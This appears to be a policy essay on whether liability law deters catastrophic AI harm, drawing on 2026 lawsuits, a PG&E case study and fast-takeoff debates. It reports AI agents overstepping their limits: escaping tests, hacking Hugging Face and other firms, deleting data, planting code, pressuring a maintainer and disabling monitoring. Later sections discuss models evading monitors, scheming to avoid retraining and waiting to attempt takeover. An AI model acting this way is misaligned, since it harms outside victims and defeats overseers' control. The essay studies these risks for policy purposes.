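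OpenAI is harder to judge because outsiders know much less about its cash and debts. Investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, but by one estimate it had lost $5 billion the year before. Trout thought it might not have $20 billion on hand and could not say whether investors would supply more money or try to get out. OpenAI could probably pay that much today, given that investors put $117.6 billion into Anthropic in a single month. But that evidence is indirect and comes from a time when neither company had caused a disaster.

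A $20 billion liability would have exceeded the entire value of some smaller developers. In mid-2025 Trout put the value of Imbue, an American start-up, at about $1 billion and that of Mistral, a French one, at about $6 billion. A developer of any size takes on a further risk if it publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then copy and run the model, and the developer cannot recall it after an accident, so claims could continue after the developer's money had run out.

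### Developers whose assets a court cannot reach

A court can usually seize only assets in its own country. Weil warned in 2024 that victims may struggle to collect from a foreign developer that lacks substantial assets where the injuries occurred. Suppose a developer has $50 billion at home and $200 million in the United States. If American victims win $10 billion and courts in the developer's country refuse to enforce the judgment, the victims can collect only $200 million, so that is the developer's W in American courts, even though its W in its own courts is $50 billion.

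A developer could keep W low on purpose by publishing its model for anyone to download and owning almost nothing abroad. It would have more to lose if it sold its services through local offices and data centres, or if foreign customers owed it money that a court could intercept. Victims might instead sue a local company that used the model, but that company may have had no way to know about the danger or remove it.

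Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's liability judgments. In the example, a treaty could raise the amount American victims could collect from $200 million to $50 billion. It could not increase the developer's total wealth. A government that sees a developer as a national asset may also not want to help foreigners bankrupt it. Strict liability in one country could also encourage developers to move to another.

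Liability has even less influence over governments. The law shields many of them from lawsuits, and Weil argues that the threat of damages would do little to sway officials, who respond more to political than to economic incentives. If a government took over an AI developer, the developer might have far more money behind it but no longer face the threat of liability.

### When the loss reaches trillions of dollars

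Losses far above $20 billion are possible. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that someone might use an AI system to deploy a more destructive virus. The table gives rough estimates of the loss at which each type of developer would become judgment-proof and the share of a $16 trillion loss it could pay.

| Developer | Becomes judgment-proof at a loss of | Share of $16 trillion it could pay |
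| --- | --- | --- |
| Small start-up | $100 million to $5 billion | at most 0.03% |
| OpenAI | $30 billion to $300 billion | 0.2% to 1.9% |
| Anthropic | $250 billion to $875 billion | 1.6% to 5.5% |
| Large technology group | $500 billion to $2 trillion | 3% to 12.5% |
| Foreign developer with no local assets | almost nothing | almost none |

The range for OpenAI runs from a tenth to all of its March 2025 valuation, and would be higher if the company has grown much since. Anthropic's lower figure assumes that none of its business survives, and its upper figure assumes that half does. The lower figure would fall if suppliers claimed a share. For a large group, the lower figure is close to its net assets, and the upper figure assumes that most of a business worth a few trillion dollars survives. Both figures for a large group assume that victims can collect from the parent company.

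A court would probably not award the full $16 trillion, since tort law often doesn't compensate people who lose income without suffering an injury or property damage. But even a tenth of that sum, $1.6 trillion, would be more than Anthropic's market value at the offer price. The whole surplus of American property and casualty insurers would cover about 7% of the $16 trillion.

The differences between developers still affect whether they would take a precaution. In the earlier example, a $50 million precaution halved a 0.01% yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss. A developer that could pay $250 billion would save $12.5 million a year in expected damages by taking it, and one that could pay $875 billion would save about $44 million. Neither would take it for that reason alone. A large group that could pay $2 trillion would take it, because it would save $100 million.

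### Whether lack of capital is the main problem

Trout was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness is not the most important distortion of developers' incentives, because Trout's earlier work, like Weil's, had treated it as the main problem. Part of the argument is that $20 billion is not a large sum for most of the leading companies, and Anthropic's growth has made that more convincing. By the estimates in the table, this part of the argument does not hold for a loss of several trillion dollars.

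Trout also doubts that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, or Musk would behave very differently if they had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash in case of a major accident. That may be right, but it is weak evidence about the largest losses. An extra $80 billion would cover only half a percent of a $16 trillion loss, so the requirement should barely change anyone's behaviour even if lack of capital were the whole problem.

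Trout also argues, more convincingly, that the standard model counts only the money a company has now and ignores the future profits it would lose by failing. If a disaster destroyed Anthropic, victims might collect no more than $250 billion, but shareholders would lose $1.5 trillion. Counting that loss, the $50 million precaution would save shareholders $75 million a year, so they would want the company to take it. Most of that incentive would exist even without lawsuits, because customers could leave the company anyway. The incentive is also limited, because shareholders would lose the same $1.5 trillion whether the disaster cost the public $2 trillion or $16 trillion.

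A developer's leaders may also care about more than money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust that is meant to have no financial stake in the company can choose most of its directors. This structure would allow Anthropic to pay for precautions that liability gives it no reason to take, but it leaves that decision to the directors.

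Trout considers the race between developers, overconfidence, and the difficulty of profiting from safety research that competitors can copy to be more serious distortions. As evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks, Trout cites reports that leading developers have rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after release. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70% thought safety research should have higher priority. This evidence suggests that companies take too little care, but it doesn't show why. A company might rush or delay tests because it is racing, because it could never pay for a catastrophe, or both.

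Which problem matters more depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion would gain $50 billion by releasing a system before its rivals, mostly at their expense, and could remove some risk of a $16 trillion loss by waiting:

- **If the risk is 0.01%**, waiting would prevent $1.6 billion of expected harm. Even a developer that could pay for everything would release the system, so the race is the main problem and more capital would not help.
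- **If the risk is 1%**, waiting would prevent $160 billion of expected harm. A developer that could pay for everything would wait. The actual developer can lose only $1.5 trillion, so waiting would save it $15 billion, and it would release the system.

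## Judging whether smaller harms would deter in time

All the leading developers could pay for a $100 million loss, although no developer could pay for a $16 trillion one. In a slow takeoff the smaller loss happens first, and paying for it might make a developer more careful before its systems can cause the larger one.

### How an early harm can change a developer's behaviour

Victims of a small accident can collect in full, so a developer that has paid $100 million knows it will save that much by preventing a repeat. But $100 million is 0.04% of the $250 billion in cash Anthropic could draw on. A payment that size gives a developer little reason to worry about a catastrophe, so some proposals would add damages for near misses.

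An early case also lets courts decide who is liable. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. But few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent goes rogue, or how careful its developer must be, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Suppose a developer's next system has a 20% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $30 million safeguard would halve that chance, preventing $100 million of expected harm. If the developer thinks victims have a 25% chance of winning in court, the safeguard would save it $25 million in expected damages, so it wouldn't buy the safeguard. If an earlier ruling had raised that chance to 80%, the safeguard would save it $80 million, so the developer would buy it.

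Early accidents make later ones easier to foresee, which helps plaintiffs prove negligence. They can also reveal a specific precaution that plaintiffs can cite. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Anyone hurt by a similar failure next year could argue that a careful developer would have been running that software.

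Punitive damages are harder to win because American courts generally require malice or recklessness. In the AXRP interview, Weil describes recklessness as conduct that even a normal unreasonable person would avoid. A developer that ignored a known danger would be closer to that standard than one surprised by a new one. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot", so it would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a repeat.

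Insurers also learn from small losses, but mostly about the risk of other small losses. They learn little about the risk of a catastrophe from a year without one. If 100 AI systems each had an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them did. An insurer that saw no catastrophes from 100 systems in a year could therefore not confidently rule out an annual risk of almost 3% per system.

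Investors can react much faster than courts. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, expected OpenAI's handling of the incident to affect the share price. But Anthropic revealed similar break-ins on 30 July and still sold its shares above the expected price range in November. Investors might have paid more without the incidents. They had no obviously safer company to switch to, since Meta also reported break-ins by its models (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

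### The timing test

A damages award changes a developer's next system only if the developer pays it, or confidently expects to, before training and releasing that system. If the award arrives between training and release, the developer can still delay the release or add safeguards. If it arrives after release, the developer may withdraw the system, unless it has already published the weights.

Liability can deter developers before a court rules if they can predict the ruling. Weil argues that the law could work without any developer ever paying, as long as each expected its system to probably cause a small harm it could pay for before a catastrophic one. Filan, who interviewed Weil, replied that ten cases would still be better than one, because juries vary and some victims never sue. Rulings on AI accidents are also hard to predict because there are almost no past verdicts.

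Recent lawsuits against technology companies give an idea of how long a contested claim takes:

- **Copyright.** Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying pirated books, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion about a year later. Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025) reports that a trial set for that December could have exposed it to damages of up to $1 trillion. Copyright law sets a range of damages for each work, so both sides could calculate the stakes. Victims of a new kind of AI accident would have no such price list.
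- **Deaths linked to ChatGPT.** The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 such cases and put them on hold until they had a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Only in August did the court approve the team of lawyers to lead them, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. The group had grown to 33 suits by December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).
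- **Social media.** A federal court took charge of young users' claims against social media companies in 2022. The first verdicts came from state courts in March 2026, and the first federal trial was due that June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

AI developers release new models much faster than this. Anthropic found that an early version of its Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. In its account of the incident, written later that year, Anthropic mentions five newer models: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Some of these are variants of one another, so the table uses a slower pace of one new generation every six months.

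| Dispute | Time from suit to outcome | New generations in that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors against Anthropic | about 1 year, settled | 2 |
| Families against OpenAI | more than 15 months, still pending | at least 2 |
| Young users against social media companies | about 3½ years to the first verdicts | 7 |

The families' cases show how litigation can lag behind AI development. The coordinated proceeding concerns GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. OpenAI released that model in May 2024. By July 2026, the court had not yet approved the lead lawyers, and OpenAI was already testing GPT-5.6 Sol and preparing a stronger model called Astra.

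Delay would matter less if developers were sure they would eventually pay. At an interest rate of 10%, $1 billion due in four years costs a company about $680 million today, so the delay alone removes about a third of the incentive. Uncertainty about whether it will have to pay can remove much more. Delay therefore weakens deterrence most for the first lawsuit over a new kind of harm. Once a court has established the rule, later cases may settle quickly and developers can plan for them.

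### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. It ran the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Agents tried to add harmful code to an open-source project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer, according to Dunton (2026), *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

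The institute noticed the problem on 28 July and made it public within about a week. It later said that no harm had resulted. That made the incident a harmless warning, but it also left no loss for anyone to claim, so compensatory damages could not impose a financial penalty. Even if the project had suffered a loss, a court would have had to divide responsibility between the developers and the institute, which had run the test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off.

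On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models, after searching roughly 141,000 test records. A setup error had connected the tests to the internet. One model mistook a real company for a fictional target, took data from it and deleted some of its records. Another published harmful code that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected, but does not mention paying them.

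Anthropic has since improved its monitoring, isolated its tests more securely and set stricter rules for the outside firms that run them. When it recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident as a test, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

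OpenAI's agents did the most damage. Axios reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They also entered other companies' systems. Hugging Face could probably have sued, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for complete records of what the agents had done and a large contribution of computing power for building defences, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI*. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* puts the demand at $100 million. Neither outlet reports that OpenAI paid.

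On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, and on 26 August it described its response in detail. It had paused some training of its newest models and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also delayed the release of Astra. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The investigation alone used computing time that Forlini values at between $4 million and $15 million.

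### What the lawsuits over these incidents seek

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, filed the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in on 29 September, about five weeks after OpenAI published these changes. It asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without permission. It did not ask for damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI called the suit completely without merit.

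California's attorney general sued on 16 November, almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure. The state accuses the company of misleading the public and of developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. It wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from these practices, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than compensating Hugging Face would, if the court found that the practices had been very profitable.

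Other state suits mainly concern harm to users. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states did so on 14 October. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. They also mention rogue agents, and Iowa makes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of them (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

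OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident passes part of the timing test, because the incident led the company to change how it trained and released its next models within weeks. But no court had ordered OpenAI to pay anything, and nobody had yet sued over the break-in, so any effect of liability must have come from the expectation of lawsuits. OpenAI had reason to expect them by 4 August, when 15 state attorneys general told it to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Even if no one could sue, OpenAI would have had good reasons to act, because it had a planned share sale to protect and its agents had broken into its own systems as well as other people's.

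On the day the parents in the Raine case sued OpenAI, the company published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The suit, or the publicity around it, may have prompted the announcement, which came long before a court could have ordered a payment.

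### Warnings that never become lawsuits

Nobody can sue over an incident they don't know about. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed until August because the company's first search missed some of the records. By then Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had also broken into real systems, so a lawsuit over the January break-in would have come too late to influence either model's training.

Developers may also never find some incidents. When reporters asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether its agents had hacked other systems, he replied, "There could be, yeah." Later reports described earlier attacks on a software library and on Australian government websites. Better monitoring should help, but monitors can also miss incidents. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the outside systems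 as simulated.

Liability can give developers a reason to keep quiet about incidents. The non-profit's complaint quotes OpenAI's account of the break-in, the eight states cite the company's admissions, and California cites OpenAI's later report that agents had disabled monitoring. A developer that sees disclosures used this way may put less in its next report. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that even the detailed report of 26 August left some matters undisclosed. A White House task force told developers in October that they must disclose incidents immediately, but did not specify what would happen to those that didn't.

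A private settlement can hide an incident if the victim agrees not to discuss it, and it leaves no ruling for other victims to use. A lawyer for the authors who sued Anthropic said that their settlement set a precedent for AI companies, but a settlement does not bind other courts. It did show other developers how much Anthropic agreed to pay, which a confidential settlement would not have done.

Some harms are too small for each victim to sue over. Suppose an AI system costs 10 million people $20 each, for a total of $200 million. Weil says that only one in 10,000 victims of some harms might sue. At that rate, the developer would pay $20,000. Class actions and suits by state attorneys general can recover more, but someone first has to notice the pattern and trace it to one developer.

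When there are only a few victims, their priorities matter a lot. Hugging Face had an obvious claim, but its chief executive wanted information and computing power. That choice may have been sensible for the company and even for the public, since other researchers could study the records, but it meant that no court would decide what OpenAI owed a company its agents had hacked.

### Pacific Gas and Electric's repeated disasters

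Early harms can reach the courts, cost a company billions of dollars and still fail to prevent a larger one. Pacific Gas and Electric, or PG&E, supplies gas and electricity to much of northern and central California. It caused a series of disasters over eight years:

| Year | Event | Deaths | Approximate cost to PG&E and its insurers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | San Bruno gas pipeline explosion | 8 | $565 million to victims and a $1.6 billion penalty |
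| 2015 | Butte Fire | 2 | $1.1 billion |
| 2017 | Northern California fires | 44, about half in a fire that investigators did not blame on PG&E | included in the figure for 2018 |
| 2018 | Camp Fire | 85 | $25.5 billion, including the 2017 fires |

PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, expecting claims of $30 billion or more from the fires of 2017 and 2018. It later agreed to pay individual victims $13.5 billion, half of it in its own shares.

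Slow courts explain only part of this. PG&E had settled most of the San Bruno claims by 2013, and state regulators imposed the $1.6 billion penalty in 2015, more than three years before the Camp Fire. PG&E had not yet paid for the 2017 fires when the Camp Fire started 13 months later, so they don't pass the timing test in the same way. But it clearly expected a large bill, since the possible claims led it to stop paying dividends in December 2017.

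The liability rule was not too lenient either. California courts make utilities pay for property damage their equipment causes, even if the utility was not negligent. A federal jury also convicted PG&E in 2016 of crimes connected with the San Bruno explosion, although the fine was only $3 million.

The accidents had different causes. A defective weld in a pipe from 1956 failed at San Bruno. The Butte Fire started when a tree touched a power line. The Camp Fire started when a worn hook broke on a transmission tower that was almost a century old. Regulators directed about half of the San Bruno penalty towards the safety of gas pipelines, which did not make the tower safer. After the 2017 fires, PG&E began cutting power in dangerous weather, but in 2018 that programme did not cover lines with as high a voltage as the one that started the Camp Fire.

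Others also bore much of the cost. Insurers reimbursed PG&E for most of what it paid to victims of San Bruno and the Butte Fire. In September 2018, two months before the Camp Fire, California enacted a law letting PG&E charge its customers for some of the cost of the 2017 fires. If managers had expected such help, they would have had less reason to spend money preventing fires.

PG&E's losses from the 2017 fires may even have weakened its incentive to prevent the next one. Its shares were worth about $25 billion just before the Camp Fire. If it already owed $15 billion for the 2017 fires, its shareholders had only $10 billion left to lose. An AI developer could be in the same position if it still owed unpaid claims from several medium-sized accidents when deciding whether to release a more dangerous system.

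PG&E did change after its bankruptcy. In October 2019 it cut off power to more than two million people to avoid starting fires. Those cuts were very disruptive, and courts and regulators were by then supervising the company closely, so the cuts don't show that the damages alone had made it careful. Its earlier record is also hard to interpret, because years of drought had made fires more destructive and PG&E might have started even more of them without the earlier lawsuits.

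Liability could work better on AI developers than on PG&E, because they have no captive customers to charge for past accidents and can change software faster than a utility can replace old towers. But PG&E had operated its equipment for decades, and the danger from falling trees and worn metal was well understood. AI developers have less time to learn from each accident and know less about what might cause the next one.

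### Whether small AI accidents share a cause with large ones

Fixing the cause of a small accident prevents a catastrophe only if the two share that cause. A filter that stops a chatbot from encouraging suicide will not stop an agent from leaving its test environment and hacking other companies. The many lawsuits over ChatGPT could therefore make OpenAI's chatbots much safer without affecting the risk from its agents. A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the larger danger in place.

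The break-ins seem more relevant to a catastrophe. Anthropic says they did not involve a new kind of misbehaviour. Its models had already shown milder forms of the same problems, such as inventing excuses for fixing prices in a business test and searching recklessly for users' passwords. The milder cases came first, as a slow takeoff requires. But although Anthropic had noticed them, its pre-release checks did not reveal that a model might behave as badly as Mythos 5 did.

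Weil admits not knowing how often smaller failures of the same kind would precede catastrophic ones, and thinks other policies are needed for cases where they don't. When a system tries to cheat but is easy to catch, its developer learns of the fault and its victims can sue. A more capable system with the same fault might leave no evidence until it had caused a loss too large for anyone to pay for.

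## Judging what deterrence remains when the first serious harm is too large to pay for

In a fast takeoff, the first serious accident may cost more than any developer could pay, and no earlier lawsuit will have made developers more careful. Liability can then fail in three ways, depending on how much of society survives:

- **The developer goes bankrupt.** Courts still work and victims can sue, but they collect only a small part of what the court awards. Weil's example of a system that kills a million people belongs here. In the AXRP interview, Filan notes that American regulators value a life at about $10 million, which would put that loss at $10 trillion. Courts tend to award somewhat less, because tort law does not count what a life was worth to the person who lost it. At the regulators' figure, the $131 billion that Anthropic held before its share sales in November would have covered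 about 13,000 deaths, and the roughly $250 billion it had afterwards would cover 25,000.
- **The courts stop working.** Victims have claims, but nobody can hear them or enforce a judgment. A war or the collapse of a government could cause this, and so could an AI system that seized control and left people alive.
- **No one is left to sue.** This is human extinction.

A developer bankrupted by damages loses everything it has, but it pays nothing if the disaster destroys the courts or kills everyone. Liability can therefore give a developer a financial reason to prefer the larger disaster. Suppose a developer with $100 billion has an AI system with a 0.1% chance of causing a collapse that would destroy the courts. An emergency shutdown mechanism would limit the damage to $1 trillion and leave the courts open. Installing it would raise the developer's expected damages from zero to $100 million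 (0.1% of its $100 billion). The developer would probably install it despite the added liability, because its owners and staff would also suffer in the collapse.

More capital or insurance would help only with bankruptcy. Neither would make a difference if nobody could bring a claim.

### When the developer stands to gain a fortune

Weil describes a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, which gives it an expected gain of $50 billion. Weil calls this a good bet for the company but a bad one for the world.

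Regulators value a life at $10 million, which means people would want about $10 each to accept a one-in-a-million chance of death. For eight billion people that comes to $80 billion, which is more than the company's expected gain. But the company's expected damages are zero, because extinction leaves no plaintiffs. Even if a court survived and took $100 billion from the company, the expected damages would be only $100,000. That might stop the company from releasing a system it expected to earn $50,000 from, but it wouldn't affect a decision worth $50 billion.

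On these figures, the bet could still be good for the world overall, because a system that earned its developer so much would probably benefit its customers too, and the combined benefits might exceed $80 billion. Weil reaches a firmer conclusion by also counting the loss of all future civilisation, which the $80 billion leaves out.

### Survival, share value and reputation

The people who run an AI company would also die in an extinction. Weil accepts that this gives them some reason to be careful, but much less than if they felt the deaths of eight billion people as their own. If each of a company's 5,000 employees valued avoiding the one-in-a-million risk at $10, their combined valuation would be $50,000.

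Fear for their own survival would deter AI company leaders far more if the risk were higher. Filan points out that many people put the chance of catastrophe from AI development as a whole above 10%. A leader who believed that of their own company's next system would have an excellent reason not to release it, but leaders who don't believe it would not be deterred. Weil expected people at Anthropic to be more cautious than those at Meta, where Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist, did not take the risk of extinction seriously.

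Competition can make even a sincere fear of death a weaker deterrent. Suppose five developers are each about to release a system with an independent 1% chance of killing everyone, for a total risk of 4.9%. If one company withdraws, it gives up all its profits, but the risk falls only to 3.9%, so its staff still face most of the danger. If it also thinks its own system is safer than the others, it may decide that staying in the race does more good.

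Anthropic's documents show this pressure. Mowshowitz reads the company's S-1 filing as a plan to automate AI research and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic's safety policy also includes recommendations for the whole industry that are stricter than the company's own plans. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In principle, a liability rule that covered every developer could slow them all down together, but only if they all expected to pay, and in these cases none of them would.

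Shareholders stand to lose more than victims could collect. If a company is worth $1.5 trillion and expects to gain $50 billion from a release, its shareholders should want to hold back once the chance of a disaster that wipes out the company exceeds about 3.3%. If the disaster is extinction, each one-in-a-million chance of it adds $80 billion of expected harm, so the deaths alone outweigh the $50 billion gain at odds of about one in 1.6 million. Between those two probabilities, the release is good for shareholders and bad for everyone else, unless other people gain a great deal from it.

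Reputation deters developers only if outsiders can see the danger. Customers and investors could react to the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI disclosed it. But they can't tell a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe from one with a one-in-a-million chance if both have behaved well so far. Like liability, reputation depends on some smaller failures happening first, because customers and investors will have no opportunity to take their business elsewhere if the first visible failure is the catastrophe.

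### Whether catastrophes come without near misses

Hanson thinks there would be plenty of smaller failures. *Foom Liability* is named after "foom", slang for a very fast takeoff in which an AI system improves itself. For foom to end in extinction, many things must go wrong together. The system must find a huge improvement that its rivals lack and that helps with a very wide range of tasks. Its values must change while its owners fail to notice or act. It must then hide its plans or fight off its owners, and it must be capable enough to kill everyone.

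If any of these conditions is missing, the result may be a near miss. The system might try to hide its plans and get caught, or escape but be unable to do much damage. Hanson argues that because the extreme scenario is so specific, there are probably many more milder ones. Companies that had to pay for the milder failures would work to prevent them, and much of that work would also make the worst case less likely. If near misses were rare, Hanson adds, lawsuits over them would be rare too, so the rule would cost the industry little.

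Commenters on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, replied that the people most worried about foom don't expect near misses. A system clever enough to take over would realise that it was more likely to succeed if it waited. Half of attempts made at a 50% chance of success would fail and might leave someone able to sue, but only one in 10,000 would fail if the system waited until its chance was 99.99%. A system that was improving quickly might not have to wait long, which would leave its developer little time to catch it.

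The commenter who made this argument was not persuaded by it and thought near misses were likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people who fear foom, was also more favourable to Hanson's proposal than one would expect from the argument, writing, "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping."

Weil gives several reasons why a dangerous system might act too early:

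- **It may have narrow aims.** Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. It wants only to finish the trial, so it may not care if someone discovers what it did afterwards.
- **Waiting may be risky for the system.** Its developer might change its goals in further training. Weil draws here on the work of Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies how AI systems might scheme against their developers. A system in this position might attempt a takeover with poor odds.
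- **A similar system may fail first.** Even if one system gave no warning, a slightly different one might, and a developer can't be sure which kind it has built.

Hanson counts scenarios, but deterrence depends on how probable they are and whether they come first. There may be thousands of ways for a takeover to fail, all of them unlikely for a system that can plan well. The critics' argument applies only to systems that can conceal their aims and wait, not to a system that causes a catastrophe through carelessness or by misunderstanding an instruction.

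The break-ins of 2026 support Hanson's view for current systems, because the agents attacked real companies while still far too weak to cause a catastrophe. But the break-ins can't show what a more capable system would do, since a system waiting for a better opportunity would cause no incidents. A long run of accidents caused by careless systems would be consistent with either view.

For liability to deter developers, near misses must also do enough harm to support a claim, but no more than the developer can pay for. Another objection on Hanson's blog was that developers would stop most attempts before anyone was hurt, while a worse attempt might be a bioweapon that killed half the population. No one could claim anything in the first case, and the developer would be bankrupt in the second. The Hugging Face break-in shows that harms between these extremes occur, as Hugging Face could have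 claimed an amount that OpenAI was able to pay.

Commenters also warned that developers would hide near misses. Hanson replied that companies would still want to prevent the failures that stay secret, because the same precautions prevent failures that become public. That seems right if secrets are hard to keep, but if secrecy is cheap, a company may spend its money on that instead of prevention. One commenter suggested that an employee could bet against the company's shares and then leak the story, which would at least make secrets more expensive to keep.

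In *The limits of liability*, Weil concedes that damages for near misses would not reduce a risk that is unlikely to produce any.

### Deterrence before anyone sues

Even if near misses are likely, a fast takeoff may leave no time for a court to rule on one. Weil's argument that developers need only expect to pay damages to be deterred matters most in that case. Suppose a law sets the damages for a certain kind of near miss at $5 billion, and a developer thinks its next system has a 20% chance of causing one. The developer would then spend up to $1 billion, its expected damages, to remove the risk before anyone sues.

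Courts can't create that expectation in advance, because they rule only on the disputes people bring to them. Their first decision about a new kind of harm has to come after the harm, and in a fast takeoff it could come after the catastrophe.

Developers also have little reason to predict that courts would rule this way. Weil thinks American courts are unlikely, without a push, to treat software development as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. Weil thinks courts are even less likely to award punitive damages without malice or recklessness. Shavell and the economist Mitchell Polinsky argued decades ago for basing punitive damages on the chance that a wrongdoer escapes paying, but courts have not followed their advice. A developer that knew this history would not set aside much money for an award that no court had ever made.

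A statute can solve this problem if legislators pass it early enough. State legislatures can override judge-made rules, and a developer can read a statute before it decides what to train. Weil suggests that a statute might also provide the fair notice the Constitution requires, without which the Supreme Court could strike down a large punitive award.

The developer must also believe that the statute will last. A legislature that passes a strict law may soften it when a large employer is about to go bankrupt, as California did when it let PG&E charge its customers for some of the cost of the 2017 fires. If developers expected the same treatment, the law would deter them less.

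Passing a statute early does not help if the catastrophe comes without a near miss first. If the developer in the example thought the chance of a near miss was 0.1%, the same law would give it expected damages of only $5 million. Making the developer liable for the catastrophe itself would add no more than it could pay, and for extinction it would add nothing. An early statute therefore helps when smaller harms come before the catastrophe but too quickly for the courts to respond.

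### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team examined test results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

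The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year.

The factor of two is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the test results, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Outsiders can't check most of the case for it, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The finding is somewhat more credible because the METR team had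 not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

If the overall pace of progress has doubled, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both more computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes experiments, which also need computing power. In a simple model where researchers' work and experiments matter equally, the work must speed up by the square of that two-to-threefold increase, or four to nine times.

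Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest improvements come first and each later one takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models. If better AI keeps making researchers faster, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. That requires the gains to keep outpacing the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and one year of data can't establish that they will.

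In its own statement on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-driven progress. The company meets this threshold if it sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at twice the pace they would without much help from AI. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration. Anthropic based its conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner notes that the company did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

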